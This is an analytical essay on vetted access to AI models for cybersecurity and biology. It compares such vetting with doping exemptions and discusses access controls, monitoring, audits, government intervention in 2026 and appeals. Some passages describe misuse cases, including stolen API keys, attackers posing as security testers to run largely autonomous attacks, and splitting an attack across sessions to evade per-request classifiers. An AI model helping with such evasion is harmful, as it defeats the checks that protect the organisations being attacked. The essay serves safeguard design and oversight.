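Wybitul proposes narrower permissions. With advice from experts, a developer would divide sensitive knowledge into content categories and choose a form of verification for each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, users who wanted protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would have to verify their identity, and users who asked about viral surface proteins would need a biosafety certification. The system would classify each answer as the model produced it and check whether the user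 had permission for that category.

The categories could be quite narrow. Wybitul divides work with a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using the specialized equipment, and experts would rate each part separately. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. The system's response could also depend on the classifier's confidence that an answer belonged to a restricted category. If confidence was high, the system would refuse and tell the user which verification was missing. If confidence was low, the system could allow the answer but keep a more detailed log or review the answer before release.

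Wybitul did not test the proposal, but he described three ways to build it. A developer could train a separate model for each set of permissions, which would be secure but very expensive. It could use classifiers outside the model, which already exist but can miss things because they are often less capable than the model they monitor. Or it could store each category of knowledge in its own module inside one model, so that a user who evaded the permission check by keeping a module switched off would also lose the knowledge in it.

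Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a design similar to the last of these in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added four small modules to a language model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When the model trained on a virology text, the virology module always learned from it, but the shared part of the model learned from it only about half the time. Switching the module off later removed much of what the model had learned about virology. Each module can be on or off, so a developer could serve 16 versions of the model after training it once.

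The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a field by how well it predicted text from that field. A score of 1 matches an ordinary model trained on everything, and a score of 0.6 matches that model after 60% of its training. In one experiment, half of the training texts had no subject label, as would probably happen in practice. The modular model scored 0.60 in fields that were switched off. Models trained without the labeled texts in those fields scored 0.85, because they still learned from the unlabeled ones.

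A score of 0.60 is far from ignorance, although some of it reflects general language skill rather than knowledge of virology. The separation grew clearer in larger models, but the largest had only 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would persist after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

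Even if the modules worked perfectly, they would only partly solve the problem of excess capability. A developer could give a vaccine laboratory virology capabilities without cybersecurity ones, but Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap heavily. Wybitul has the same difficulty with fine categories, because every component of some harmful projects may also be essential to harmless ones. Permission to write exploits for web applications would exclude attacks on power grids but, like an exemption that names the drug but not the dose, it would still be broad, covering every web application in the world.

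To fit the permission to the task, a developer would have to limit which systems the model can attack. It could run the model on its own computers and let it connect only to the addresses in the client's contract. The model could then not attack anyone else directly, but the tester could still copy the finished exploit and use it elsewhere. The developer could prevent this by withholding the code, but the tester may need it for the client's report.

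### A need of the applicant's own making

Steroids can leave a doper with a real need for testosterone, but misusing an AI model rarely creates a need for more AI.

A business might come close to creating its own need through unapproved use. Suppose a security company has approval only for internal work but secretly uses its access to serve customers. It then applies for permission to serve them, arguing that they now depend on the service. Anthropic treats the unapproved service as grounds for removal from the program, so it doesn't need to consider what caused the need.

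A developer could also check whether it had banned an applicant before. It would be less likely to find a ban by another company unless the companies shared records. The check would serve a different purpose from the rule in sport, because past misuse of AI matters mostly as a warning of future misuse.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A wrong exemption in sport mainly harms rivals, who chose to compete and may lose a medal, whereas a wrong approval in AI can harm people who have never heard of the program, possibly in very large numbers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which concluded that general-purpose AI can give laboratory instructions and troubleshooting relevant to biological and chemical weapons. That report also stressed that the added real-world risk is hard to estimate because there are practical barriers to producing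 an effective weapon.

Experiments have not resolved this. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on SecureBio's refusal benchmark, describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to virology, some of them with AI help. The AI group did not do significantly better overall, though it showed signs of a benefit on some steps. Many people in both groups failed to complete the whole procedure, so the trial could have missed a real effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

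Wrongly granted exemptions are also harder to undo in AI. A sports body can withdraw an exemption, and an athlete who wants to keep the advantage usually has to keep taking the drug. An attacker may need only one good answer from an AI model, and closing the account doesn't erase the attacker's copy of it. An exploit stops working on systems whose owners fix the flaw, but knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible doesn't expire in this way.

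One remedy is to keep the most sensitive material in a secure system where users can work with it but take out only checked results, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. This suits datasets better than chatbots, because a chatbot's answer is itself the output that someone would have to check.

Anti-doping officials can also take a urine sample from any athlete under their authority, including those who never applied for an exemption. AI developers can read requests on their own systems, which tells them more about a user's plans than a urine sample would. But they can't routinely see what the user does with an answer, and they usually can't tell from malicious software which model helped write it.

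AI developers have an advantage over anti-doping authorities because an AI safeguard can block a request before the user gets anything. An athlete can often buy and take a banned drug before anyone notices, so a sports ban depends on catching people afterwards. Vetting matters more in AI than in sport because approval removes part of the safeguard.

Developers also expect more applicants. The International Testing Agency handles hundreds of exemption applications a year, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people to its cybersecurity program. A large AI company could still afford careful review of 10,000 applications. If three experts each spent an hour on each one, the work would occupy about 17 people for a year. A million applications would require about 1,700 people. Recruiting even 17 might be harder than paying them, because they would need to understand exploit development and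 be willing to review applications instead of doing technical work.

The biggest difference may be that an applicant who is refused can use another AI model. An anti-doping ban applies to athletes wherever they get the drug, while an AI safeguard covers only one company's model. Marshall and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, on 398 biology prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public. It answered 379 of them in at least four of ten attempts each. Trying five more models raised the total only to 388.

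The graders in that study checked whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, not whether it was correct, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek's help was as good as a leading model's. Substitutes are a growing problem in cybersecurity too. When OpenAI started its program, it wrote in *Trusted access for cyber* that it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

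No law currently closes this gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that there is no binding system for verifying who gets access to models, and that customer checks are inconsistent across the cloud companies that host them. The European Union requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report incidents, but it partly exempts openly released models.

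The case for vetting applicants is weaker when a free model is a good substitute for the restricted one. Approving a criminal or refusing an honest applicant then does less harm, because either could use the free model instead.

### What vetting achieves with 10,000 applicants

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. Vetting that rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones would admit one malicious user and turn away about 500 honest people. Only 9 of the roughly 509 rejected applicants would be malicious, so a rejection is not a reliable sign that a particular person is dangerous.

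Whether this is a good result depends on how much harm one malicious user can do. Suppose each wrong refusal costs $10,000 in lost work and unfixed flaws. The 500 wrong refusals then cost about $5 million, and vetting keeps out nine malicious users. Vetting is worthwhile if those nine would have done more than about $560,000 of damage each on average, counting only damage they could not have done with a free model.

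Adding a strict test of need would halve the chance that the last malicious user gets in, but it would also turn away another 10% of the honest applicants who passed the basic checks, or about 950 people. Those refusals would cost $9.5 million and keep out half of one malicious user on average, so the test is worth adding only if that user would do more than $19 million of damage. By the same method, admitting nobody is better if the damage would exceed about $171 million.

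| Policy | Malicious users admitted | Honest applicants refused | Best policy if one malicious user would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | 0 | Less than $0.56 million of damage |
| Basic vetting | 1 | About 500 | $0.56 million to $19 million |
| Basic vetting and a strict test of need | 0.5 on average | About 1,450 | $19 million to $171 million |
| Admit nobody | 0 | 9,990 | More than $171 million |

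The exact thresholds mean little because nobody knows the real numbers, but the order of the policies is more useful. With these assumptions, a test of need is wasteful for help that could at worst be used to deface a website, and reasonable for help that could be used to shut down a hospital network. For help that could be used to start a pandemic, even a small chance of giving the wrong person access may be too much.

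Marshall and colleagues take a similar view of the most dangerous biology questions, which they would keep closed even to verified scientists. They would make an exception only for biosecurity specialists, who would need extra vetting and would use the access to test what a model can still do after developers have tried to make it safe.

The result also depends on a test of need catching some malicious applicants whom other checks miss. If all of those applicants can invent a convincing project, the test costs $9.5 million and catches none of them.

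### Judging people instead of needs

Critics of need-based access argue, with good reason, that a stated need is much easier to invent than a long record of responsible work. Anyone can write a plausible project description, perhaps with the help of an AI model. Verifying users' names should also deter some misuse.

OpenAI largely takes this view of cybersecurity. It wants to base access on "verification, trust signals, and accountability," although it still considers intended use. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the policy as a shift from restricting what models do toward verifying who can use the most sensitive capabilities.

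There is also a practical argument for this approach. A security team can't predict which systems it will have to defend next month, and during an attack it has no time to apply for help with each new task. Athletes with an urgent illness can start treatment and apply afterwards, but a security team can't do the same if its model refuses to help.

The history of exemptions in sport gives some support to both sides. The rider who claimed to have tendonitis got his exemption easily, which shows that a stated need can be weak evidence. But every athlete who abused an exemption did so despite having a known identity, a public record and a career to lose. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, also had an excellent record in his field.

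Judging people by their record also favors established institutions, as Carter and Butchello warn. One of their interviewees added that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A test of need could be fairer to a new researcher with a good project, if reviewers judged the project and not the university's name.

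A developer can use more than one kind of evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends tying access to "verified users and purposes." Identity and track record seem more useful for deciding whom to trust, and need for deciding how much access to give them. A well-known testing firm may deserve approval on its record alone, but that record doesn't justify giving all of its staff the ability to attack power grids.

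Nobody has published data that would show which kind of evidence best predicts misuse. A developer could compare the evidence submitted by approved users it later banned with the evidence submitted by other users. In the illustration, about one in 9,500 approved users was malicious, so a company would need roughly 285,000 approvals to have 30 cases to study. Even if misuse is ten times as common, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to combine their records to learn much.

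## How are admitted AI users monitored, and what has gone wrong?

When OpenAI and Anthropic approve an applicant, they are predicting how that person will behave, so they keep some control over the users they admit. They have to guard against account theft, customers who pass their access to outsiders (diversion), and approved users who start using their access for other purposes.

| Control | Where it applies | Failure it addresses |
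|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Individuals in OpenAI's Daybreak | Stolen accounts |
| Short-lived credentials | Anthropic's cyber program | Stolen accounts |
| Caps on users | Anthropic's two higher cyber tiers | Diversion, and to some extent theft |
| Limits on serving clients | Both companies' cyber programs | Diversion |
| Data retention | Anthropic's most capable models and its cyber program | Stolen accounts and users who turn |
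| Duty to report misuse within 24 hours | OpenAI's biology program for its general models | All three, if a colleague notices |
| Revocation | Both companies' programs | All three, after detection |

### Stolen accounts

An approved account is worth stealing because its owner has already passed the checks. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to register a hardware security key, a small device that they plug in or tap to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the secret part of the credential stays on the device, so an attacker can't easily capture it with a fake login page or copy it to another computer. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to comply.

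Software usually signs in with an API key, a long password sent with each request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have cut the criminals' access short unless they could also steal the replacement. From December 15, even the program's lowest tier, Defense Access, will stop accepting API keys. Anthropic recommends a system in which the customer's cloud service confirms the software's identity and the software receives a temporary credential.

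OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber to requests from approved internet addresses, so someone who stole a valid credential would still have to work from inside the customer's network.

### Passing access to outsiders

Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users keep the number of people with offensive capabilities small. A firm with spare places may fill them only with members of the team it named in its application. Defense Access has no default cap, and on Anthropic's Team plan everyone in the organization gets it. A cap makes it harder to share access on a large scale, although it can't stop one approved tester from running requests for a friend.

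The limits on client work serve the same purpose. If an approved firm could resell direct access to the model, one approval would admit any number of unvetted people. Besides managed services, Anthropic has begun to accept some defensive products built on Claude, if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It isn't yet taking applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

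The best-known failure of this kind happened at one of Anthropic's contractors. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for the contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group had reportedly used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

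Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group's access seems well established. The claim that the group did nothing harmful is weaker, because it came from one unnamed person. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He may be right in general, but stricter vetting of those companies would not have prevented this leak, because the contractor worked for Anthropic. A developer's controls have to cover its own suppliers as well as its customers.

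### Keeping customers' prompts

A developer has to look at what users do to catch misuse that the other controls miss. Many business customers used to have zero data retention, meaning Anthropic did not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept both for 30 days for Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes this as part of its safety work. The cyber program requires retention for its other models too, but an organization with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the whole program for internal work without retention.

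Anthropic says that checking each request separately can miss an attack split across many sessions or accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each task might have looked harmless by itself.

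Customers have good reasons to object. A penetration tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may read. By default, the cyber program also requires human review of requests that automatic systems flag, so someone at Anthropic might see this material. A company that adds a new data vendor may have to notify its own customers and rewrite its contracts. A central store of prompts would also attract thieves, as WADA's database did in 2016.

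Anthropic worked on a compromise with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. The alerts contain no prompts or answers. The system entered public beta in November 2026, and The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

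This seems to work well when the suspect is one employee of a large bank, because the bank's security team knows the employee's job and wants to catch that person. It works less well when the customer is the problem. If the owner of a five-person testing firm is breaking into companies, the alert may go to the owner. Customers can also choose fully automated review, in which no Anthropic employee reads the conversations. Anthropic would then have to rely on its automated systems to notice that nobody had acted on the alert. I think small firms with offensive access should have to accept some outside human review, even if large regulated companies don't.

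### Users who turn to other purposes

Misuse by an approved user can be harder to detect than stolen or shared access. A thief may sign in from an unusual location, and a firm that shares its access may have more active users than staff, but an approved user who turns to crime has the right device, the right credentials and a job that explains the requests. For example, a security tester with permission to attack one shop's website might ask for help attacking another shop's. The two requests could be almost identical, and the developer usually has no list of the tester's clients to check them against.

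A good record doesn't rule out misuse. In its September report, Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, those companies paid the attacker as an honest researcher. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access, and two genuine bounties would have looked good on an application, though there is no sign that this attacker had that access.

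Monitoring is harder still in biology, because the developer may know what a user is doing but not why. Anthropic could not determine whether the research behind the biology accounts it blocked was legitimate (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). In one of the five cases, a researcher wanted help with a grant proposal for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous, which some scientists do to develop vaccines (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*). Anthropic later found that the group was evading its regional restrictions. Evasion is much easier to prove than a bad motive, but vetted scientists would have no reason to evade the restrictions.

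Security work can be good cover for attackers. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a suspected state-sponsored group posed as security testers and used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. The campaign took place before either company had opened its vetted-access program for cybersecurity, so it wasn't a failure of vetting, and an identity check might have stopped the group. But if such a group recruited an employee of an approved firm, its requests would match the work the firm had described.

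Colleagues may notice misuse that the developer can't see. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research require customers to report any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorized access or breach of the terms within 24 hours. A student who sees a labmate asking the model odd questions could prompt such a report through the reporting channels that the customer must have. The duty is much less useful if the head of the laboratory is misusing the model. A customer may also hesitate to report a problem if it could lose access as a result, although hiding the problem would breach the contract.

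### Losing access

Once a developer suspects misuse, it can act quickly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access to its cyber program "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves similar discretion in its biology terms and can suspend a customer without a refund. Speed matters because an attacker given a week's notice could use that time to collect exploits.

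Honest users can lose access too. OpenAI says it removed some Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologized, asked the users to verify again, and warned that reapplying did not guarantee approval. It hasn't said how many people lost access, when, or what the problem was. Since users had to verify again, the original process may have approved some accounts without checking them properly. If so, OpenAI was probably right to remove them, but honest researchers lost access because of its mistake.

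The security rules can also lock people out. An individual whose account no longer has a qualifying hardware key can lose Daybreak approval and may have to verify their identity again. Someone who has lost every way of signing in must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key. The delay gives the real owner time to notice a thief, but it could be a serious problem for a researcher responding to an attack. Registering a second hardware key is a cheap precaution.

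### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can read the programs' rules and the cases the companies choose to publish, but they can't check much else. Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was one of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can report only misuse that it detected, and it selected the most notable cases. The period also ended before the company expanded its cyber program in October.

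The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's original cyber program loosened safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, so it would be useful to know whether any of the attackers had been members. The report's overview does not address this.

The companies have not published how many applications they receive, how many they refuse or how often they revoke access. No external audit of a vetted-access program appears to be public, whereas in sport WADA can at least review the exemption files. Without these figures or an audit, a low number of known abuses could mean that the users are honest or that the monitoring misses most of what they do.

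### A minimum audit

An independent auditor could learn a lot from four checks. The costs below are my rough estimates for one company for one year, assuming specialists' time costs $200 an hour.

| Check | What it would involve | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random file review | 300 approved applications, four hours each | $240,000 |
| Comparison with the profession | 100 hours of analysis | $20,000 |
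| Test applications | 50 false ones at $4,000 each and 50 honest ones at $500 each | $225,000 |
| Published totals | 100 hours of preparation and checking | $20,000 |

For the file review, the auditor would pick approvals at random, confirm certificates with their issuers and call the clients named in contracts. If all 300 files proved genuine, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approvals rested on false evidence of a kind the review can detect. Four hours should also leave time to compare some of the user's recent requests with the work described in the application. The auditor would need the customer's cooperation for this if the customer holds the logs, and could see only the past month under a 30-day rule. The main drawback besides the expense is reduced confidentiality, because one more person would see clients' names and perhaps their flaws.

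An auditor can easily compare the number of approvals with the size of the profession, but the comparison only shows where to investigate. If a country had 200 accredited testing firms and Anthropic had approved 500 firms there, the auditor would look for the reason. There might be an innocent one, since Anthropic also accepts small firms without accreditation. The auditor could also compare each firm's active users with the size of the team it named, which might reveal shared access. Estimating how many biologists need restricted help would be harder, because no register covers them all.

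Test applications would measure how often reviewers approve fake applicants and how often they reject honest ones. For the fake applications, the auditor would invent security-testing firms. A senior manager at the AI company would have to agree in advance without telling the reviewers, and the auditor would have to use real people's identity documents, since forging a passport is a crime. The auditor would also have to register some of the firms a year ahead to meet Anthropic's minimum age for small firms. If reviewers rejected all of 50 fake applications, the true approval rate for similar fakes would probably be below about 6%. Volunteers who do real security work but have little paperwork would submit the honest applications, which would show how often the program turns such people away.

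The published totals should cover applications, approvals, refusals and revocations for each tier, with the reasons for revocation and the number of stolen accounts. The company must already have most of these figures. As in sport, it might have to combine the smallest groups to avoid identifying anyone.

All four checks would cost about $505,000 a year, which OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford. They would still reveal little about approved users who later start misusing their access. To test for that, the auditor could arrange with a few employers for an approved tester to start making requests outside the stated job. The requests would target systems set up for the exercise, and the auditor would measure how long it takes anyone to notice. Twenty such exercises at $5,000 each would add $100,000.

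## Who should decide, and who can appeal?

OpenAI and Anthropic currently decide nearly everything about vetted access. They write the requirements, judge the applications, watch the users and remove those they no longer trust. For several weeks in 2026, the US government also helped decide which customers could use the newest models, and it still helps judge applications for Anthropic's highest cyber tier. No independent panel takes part, whereas an athlete can usually appeal to people who had no role in the original decision.

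### What happens after a refusal

The AI programs offer refused applicants much less than sport does.

| After a refusal | Athletes | Anthropic's cyber program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | In writing | Not promised | Support staff can't give details of the checks |
| Outside appeal | Usually | None offered | None offered |
| Does meeting the published criteria guarantee approval? | Yes | No | No |

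Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days, and recommends this if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. For simple mistakes, reapplying is better than an appeal. Someone who applied from the wrong account can fix the problem in a week, while Robert Berger, the shooter with heart disease, waited until 2010 for a ruling on a refusal that WADA had upheld in 2009. But reapplying is little use to applicants who don't know what they did wrong.

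At OpenAI, someone who fails the identity check may get another attempt. If the account is still ineligible, OpenAI's support staff "cannot override the decision."

The last row of the table may matter most. Berger lost his case, but it established that an athlete who proves all four criteria is entitled to an exemption. Without a similar rule for AI access, an applicant could convince an appeal panel that they met every published requirement and still have no right to it.

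Security is an argument for saying little about why an application failed, because a criminal who learns the reason can correct the application and try again. Repeated attempts are a risk even without explanations. If reviewers were fooled 10% of the time and judged each attempt afresh, a liar who applied ten times would have a 65% chance of getting in. Reviewers can compare a new application with earlier ones, but only if they realize that the same person submitted them.

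This argument justifies keeping only some reasons secret. Telling a firm that its certificate doesn't match the issuer's register reveals nothing useful, since the firm can check the register itself. But telling it that its internet address matches one used by a known criminal group would be a mistake. A developer could give the first kind of reason to the applicant and show the second kind only to an outside reviewer.

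### The developer

The developer knows more than anyone else about what its model can do. Unlike a panel that meets once a month, it can test a task on each tier, change the requirements when a new model comes out, compare a user's requests with their application, and close the account immediately if it suspects misuse.

The main objection to letting the developer decide is that it has a financial interest in the decision. It makes money from the customers it approves, and takes the blame if one of them turns out to be a criminal. A large bank brings in far more revenue than a freelancer, but a scandal involving either could be equally embarrassing. A developer that followed its own interests would therefore be lenient with large customers and strict with small ones. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic does this, but neither publishes refusals by size of customer, so outsiders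 can't rule it out.

Anthropic's "sole discretion" to withdraw cyber access lets it act quickly against an attacker, but it could act just as quickly without having the final say, by cutting off a customer first and letting someone else review the decision afterwards. Cycling stopped letting one doctor decide on exemptions alone for much the same reason.

### What the government did in June and July 2026

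On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The government would also arrange secure early access for "trusted partners" to help them strengthen their cybersecurity. Participation was voluntary, and the order did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

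Ten days later, the government used a different power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then three days old, for all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

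The concern turned out to be the Amazon report on Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in playing it down, but some outsiders were skeptical too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

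On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, at the administration's request. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI described them more mildly as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government," and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the one meant for the public. That order makes some sense, because officials could check a list of named organizations but not hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

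The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about ways to bypass those safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated the model and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" involving the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick.

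The dispute then moved from models to customers. In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. CNBC's sources said it would also decide which companies could use new models, and that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies," a statement Quartz (2026) also reported.

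Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have only made requests, but a company that had just seen its rival's best models shut down might have treated a request as an order.

### The list nobody could apply to

In August the administration settled on a framework for reviewing new models, but it briefed selected companies at the White House instead of publishing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to a source cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

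By September, companies were eager to become trusted partners, but nobody outside the administration understood how the program worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Neither the list nor its criteria appears to have been published since.

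A company that hasn't seen the standard for an exemption can neither gather evidence to meet it nor show that officials applied it wrongly. WADA publishes its criteria, so athletes can read them.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests applied to models than for the criteria applied to trusted partners. The government classifies the tests that determine whether a model is dangerous enough to review, because an enemy could learn from them what the model can do. Publishing a requirement that trusted partners run critical infrastructure, employ a security team and pass a background check would not reveal a model's capabilities.

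The government's part in Anthropic's program is easier to find out about. The company still reviews Specialized Access applications jointly with the government, but it doesn't name the agency or explain what happens if the two disagree. A refused applicant may not know whether the company or the government objected.

No law fills these gaps. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*) and does not appear to cover which customers get reduced safeguards. Auditors could examine those approvals, but the published commitments don't seem to require it.

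The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework. It had not become law by early December. Neither it nor any other bill in Congress appears to give users who are refused access a right to appeal.

### Should the government decide?

The government has information that companies lack. It can search criminal records, as the FBI does for people who work with dangerous pathogens, and it may know that a respectable-looking firm works for a foreign intelligence service. The government also doesn't earn money from each approval, and it could apply one set of rules to every developer, so that a dangerous applicant couldn't simply try the next company.

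The events of 2026 show what can go wrong without a proper procedure. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic got the export controls lifted by negotiating with officials, but customers who lost access, such as a hospital that was using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its network, had no part in those talks and could only wait.

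The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It opposes government approval of AI models in general, but argues that a regime set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. It also warns that companies will probably face retaliation if they don't submit to the voluntary tests. The Anthropic case is weak evidence for that claim, because the company says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch. The case may worry developers more than Cato's warning does, since cooperating did not protect Anthropic.

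Governments need not decide in secret. A published law gives the European Union's AI Office the power to demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, as RUSI, a British defense think tank, points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

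A government is probably best at setting the rules and checking for threats that only it can see. It is less suited to judging whether a five-person firm does competent penetration testing, and political favoritism could influence any case it handles.

### What would an independent panel need?

An independent panel would have no commercial or electoral interest in the outcome. It could decide every application, but hearing only appeals is more realistic. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, and most applicants would gain nothing from a slower decision by outsiders. An audit would show how often a developer makes mistakes, but only an appeal would help an individual applicant harmed by one.

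The panel would need people who understand exploit development or virology. Many of the best candidates work for firms that compete with the applicants, so each case would need reviewers without a conflict of interest. The reviewers would also need the developer to explain what the tier allows and why it refused access, since they can't judge the risk from the application alone.

The panel would also need to be quick. TUE committees usually have 21 days to decide, which is too long for a company under attack. In emergencies, the panel could decide within a day and grant temporary access for a narrow set of tasks. Anthropic's offer of interim access to lower tiers is a precedent.

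The cost of appeals should be manageable. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 people apply and vetting turns away about 500 honest applicants and nine malicious ones. If half of each group appeals, and three reviewers each spend two hours on every case at $200 an hour, the appeals cost about $305,000, or roughly $30 per original application. Developers could pay a fixed annual fee that does not depend on how the panel rules.

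Suppose the panel then approves 80% of the honest people who appeal and 10% of the malicious ones. It restores access to 200 honest applicants, which is worth $2 million if each wrong refusal costs $10,000. It also admits an average of about 0.5 malicious users, so the appeals are worthwhile only if such a user would do less than about $3.8 million of damage. If the damage were $19 million, the panel would have to reject about 98% of malicious applicants to break even. An appeal panel therefore has to be hardest to fool on the most dangerous tiers, where a sympathetic second hearing may do more harm than good.

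Confidentiality is a harder problem. The files would contain clients' names, unpatched flaws and perhaps intelligence about suspected criminals. Like WADA's database, they would attract thieves. The panel could reduce the risk by reading files on the developer's system and keeping only its decision, but that would make the panel more dependent on the developer.

The hardest question is who takes the blame if a panel orders Anthropic to admit a firm and the firm then attacks a bank. The public will blame Anthropic, and a court might too, so developers are unlikely to accept binding orders. A workable compromise would let the panel rule on whether an applicant meets the published criteria. The developer could still refuse on security grounds, but would have to show the panel its evidence. Applicants would have weaker rights of appeal than athletes do, though much stronger ones than they have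 now.

### One approval for several developers

A tester who wants to use both Claude and OpenAI's models must apply twice and prove many of the same facts each time. There appears to be no credential that both companies treat as approval. An approval at Anthropic doesn't even carry over to the customer's other Anthropic accounts.

Shared evidence is more common. Anthropic, for example, accepts certifications and accreditations from outside bodies. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says the organization plans to define risk tiers for biological AI tools and help build a platform that demonstrates managed access. This could be a first step toward a common system. RUSI argues for a shared standard partly because a government can more easily pressure companies that negotiate separately.

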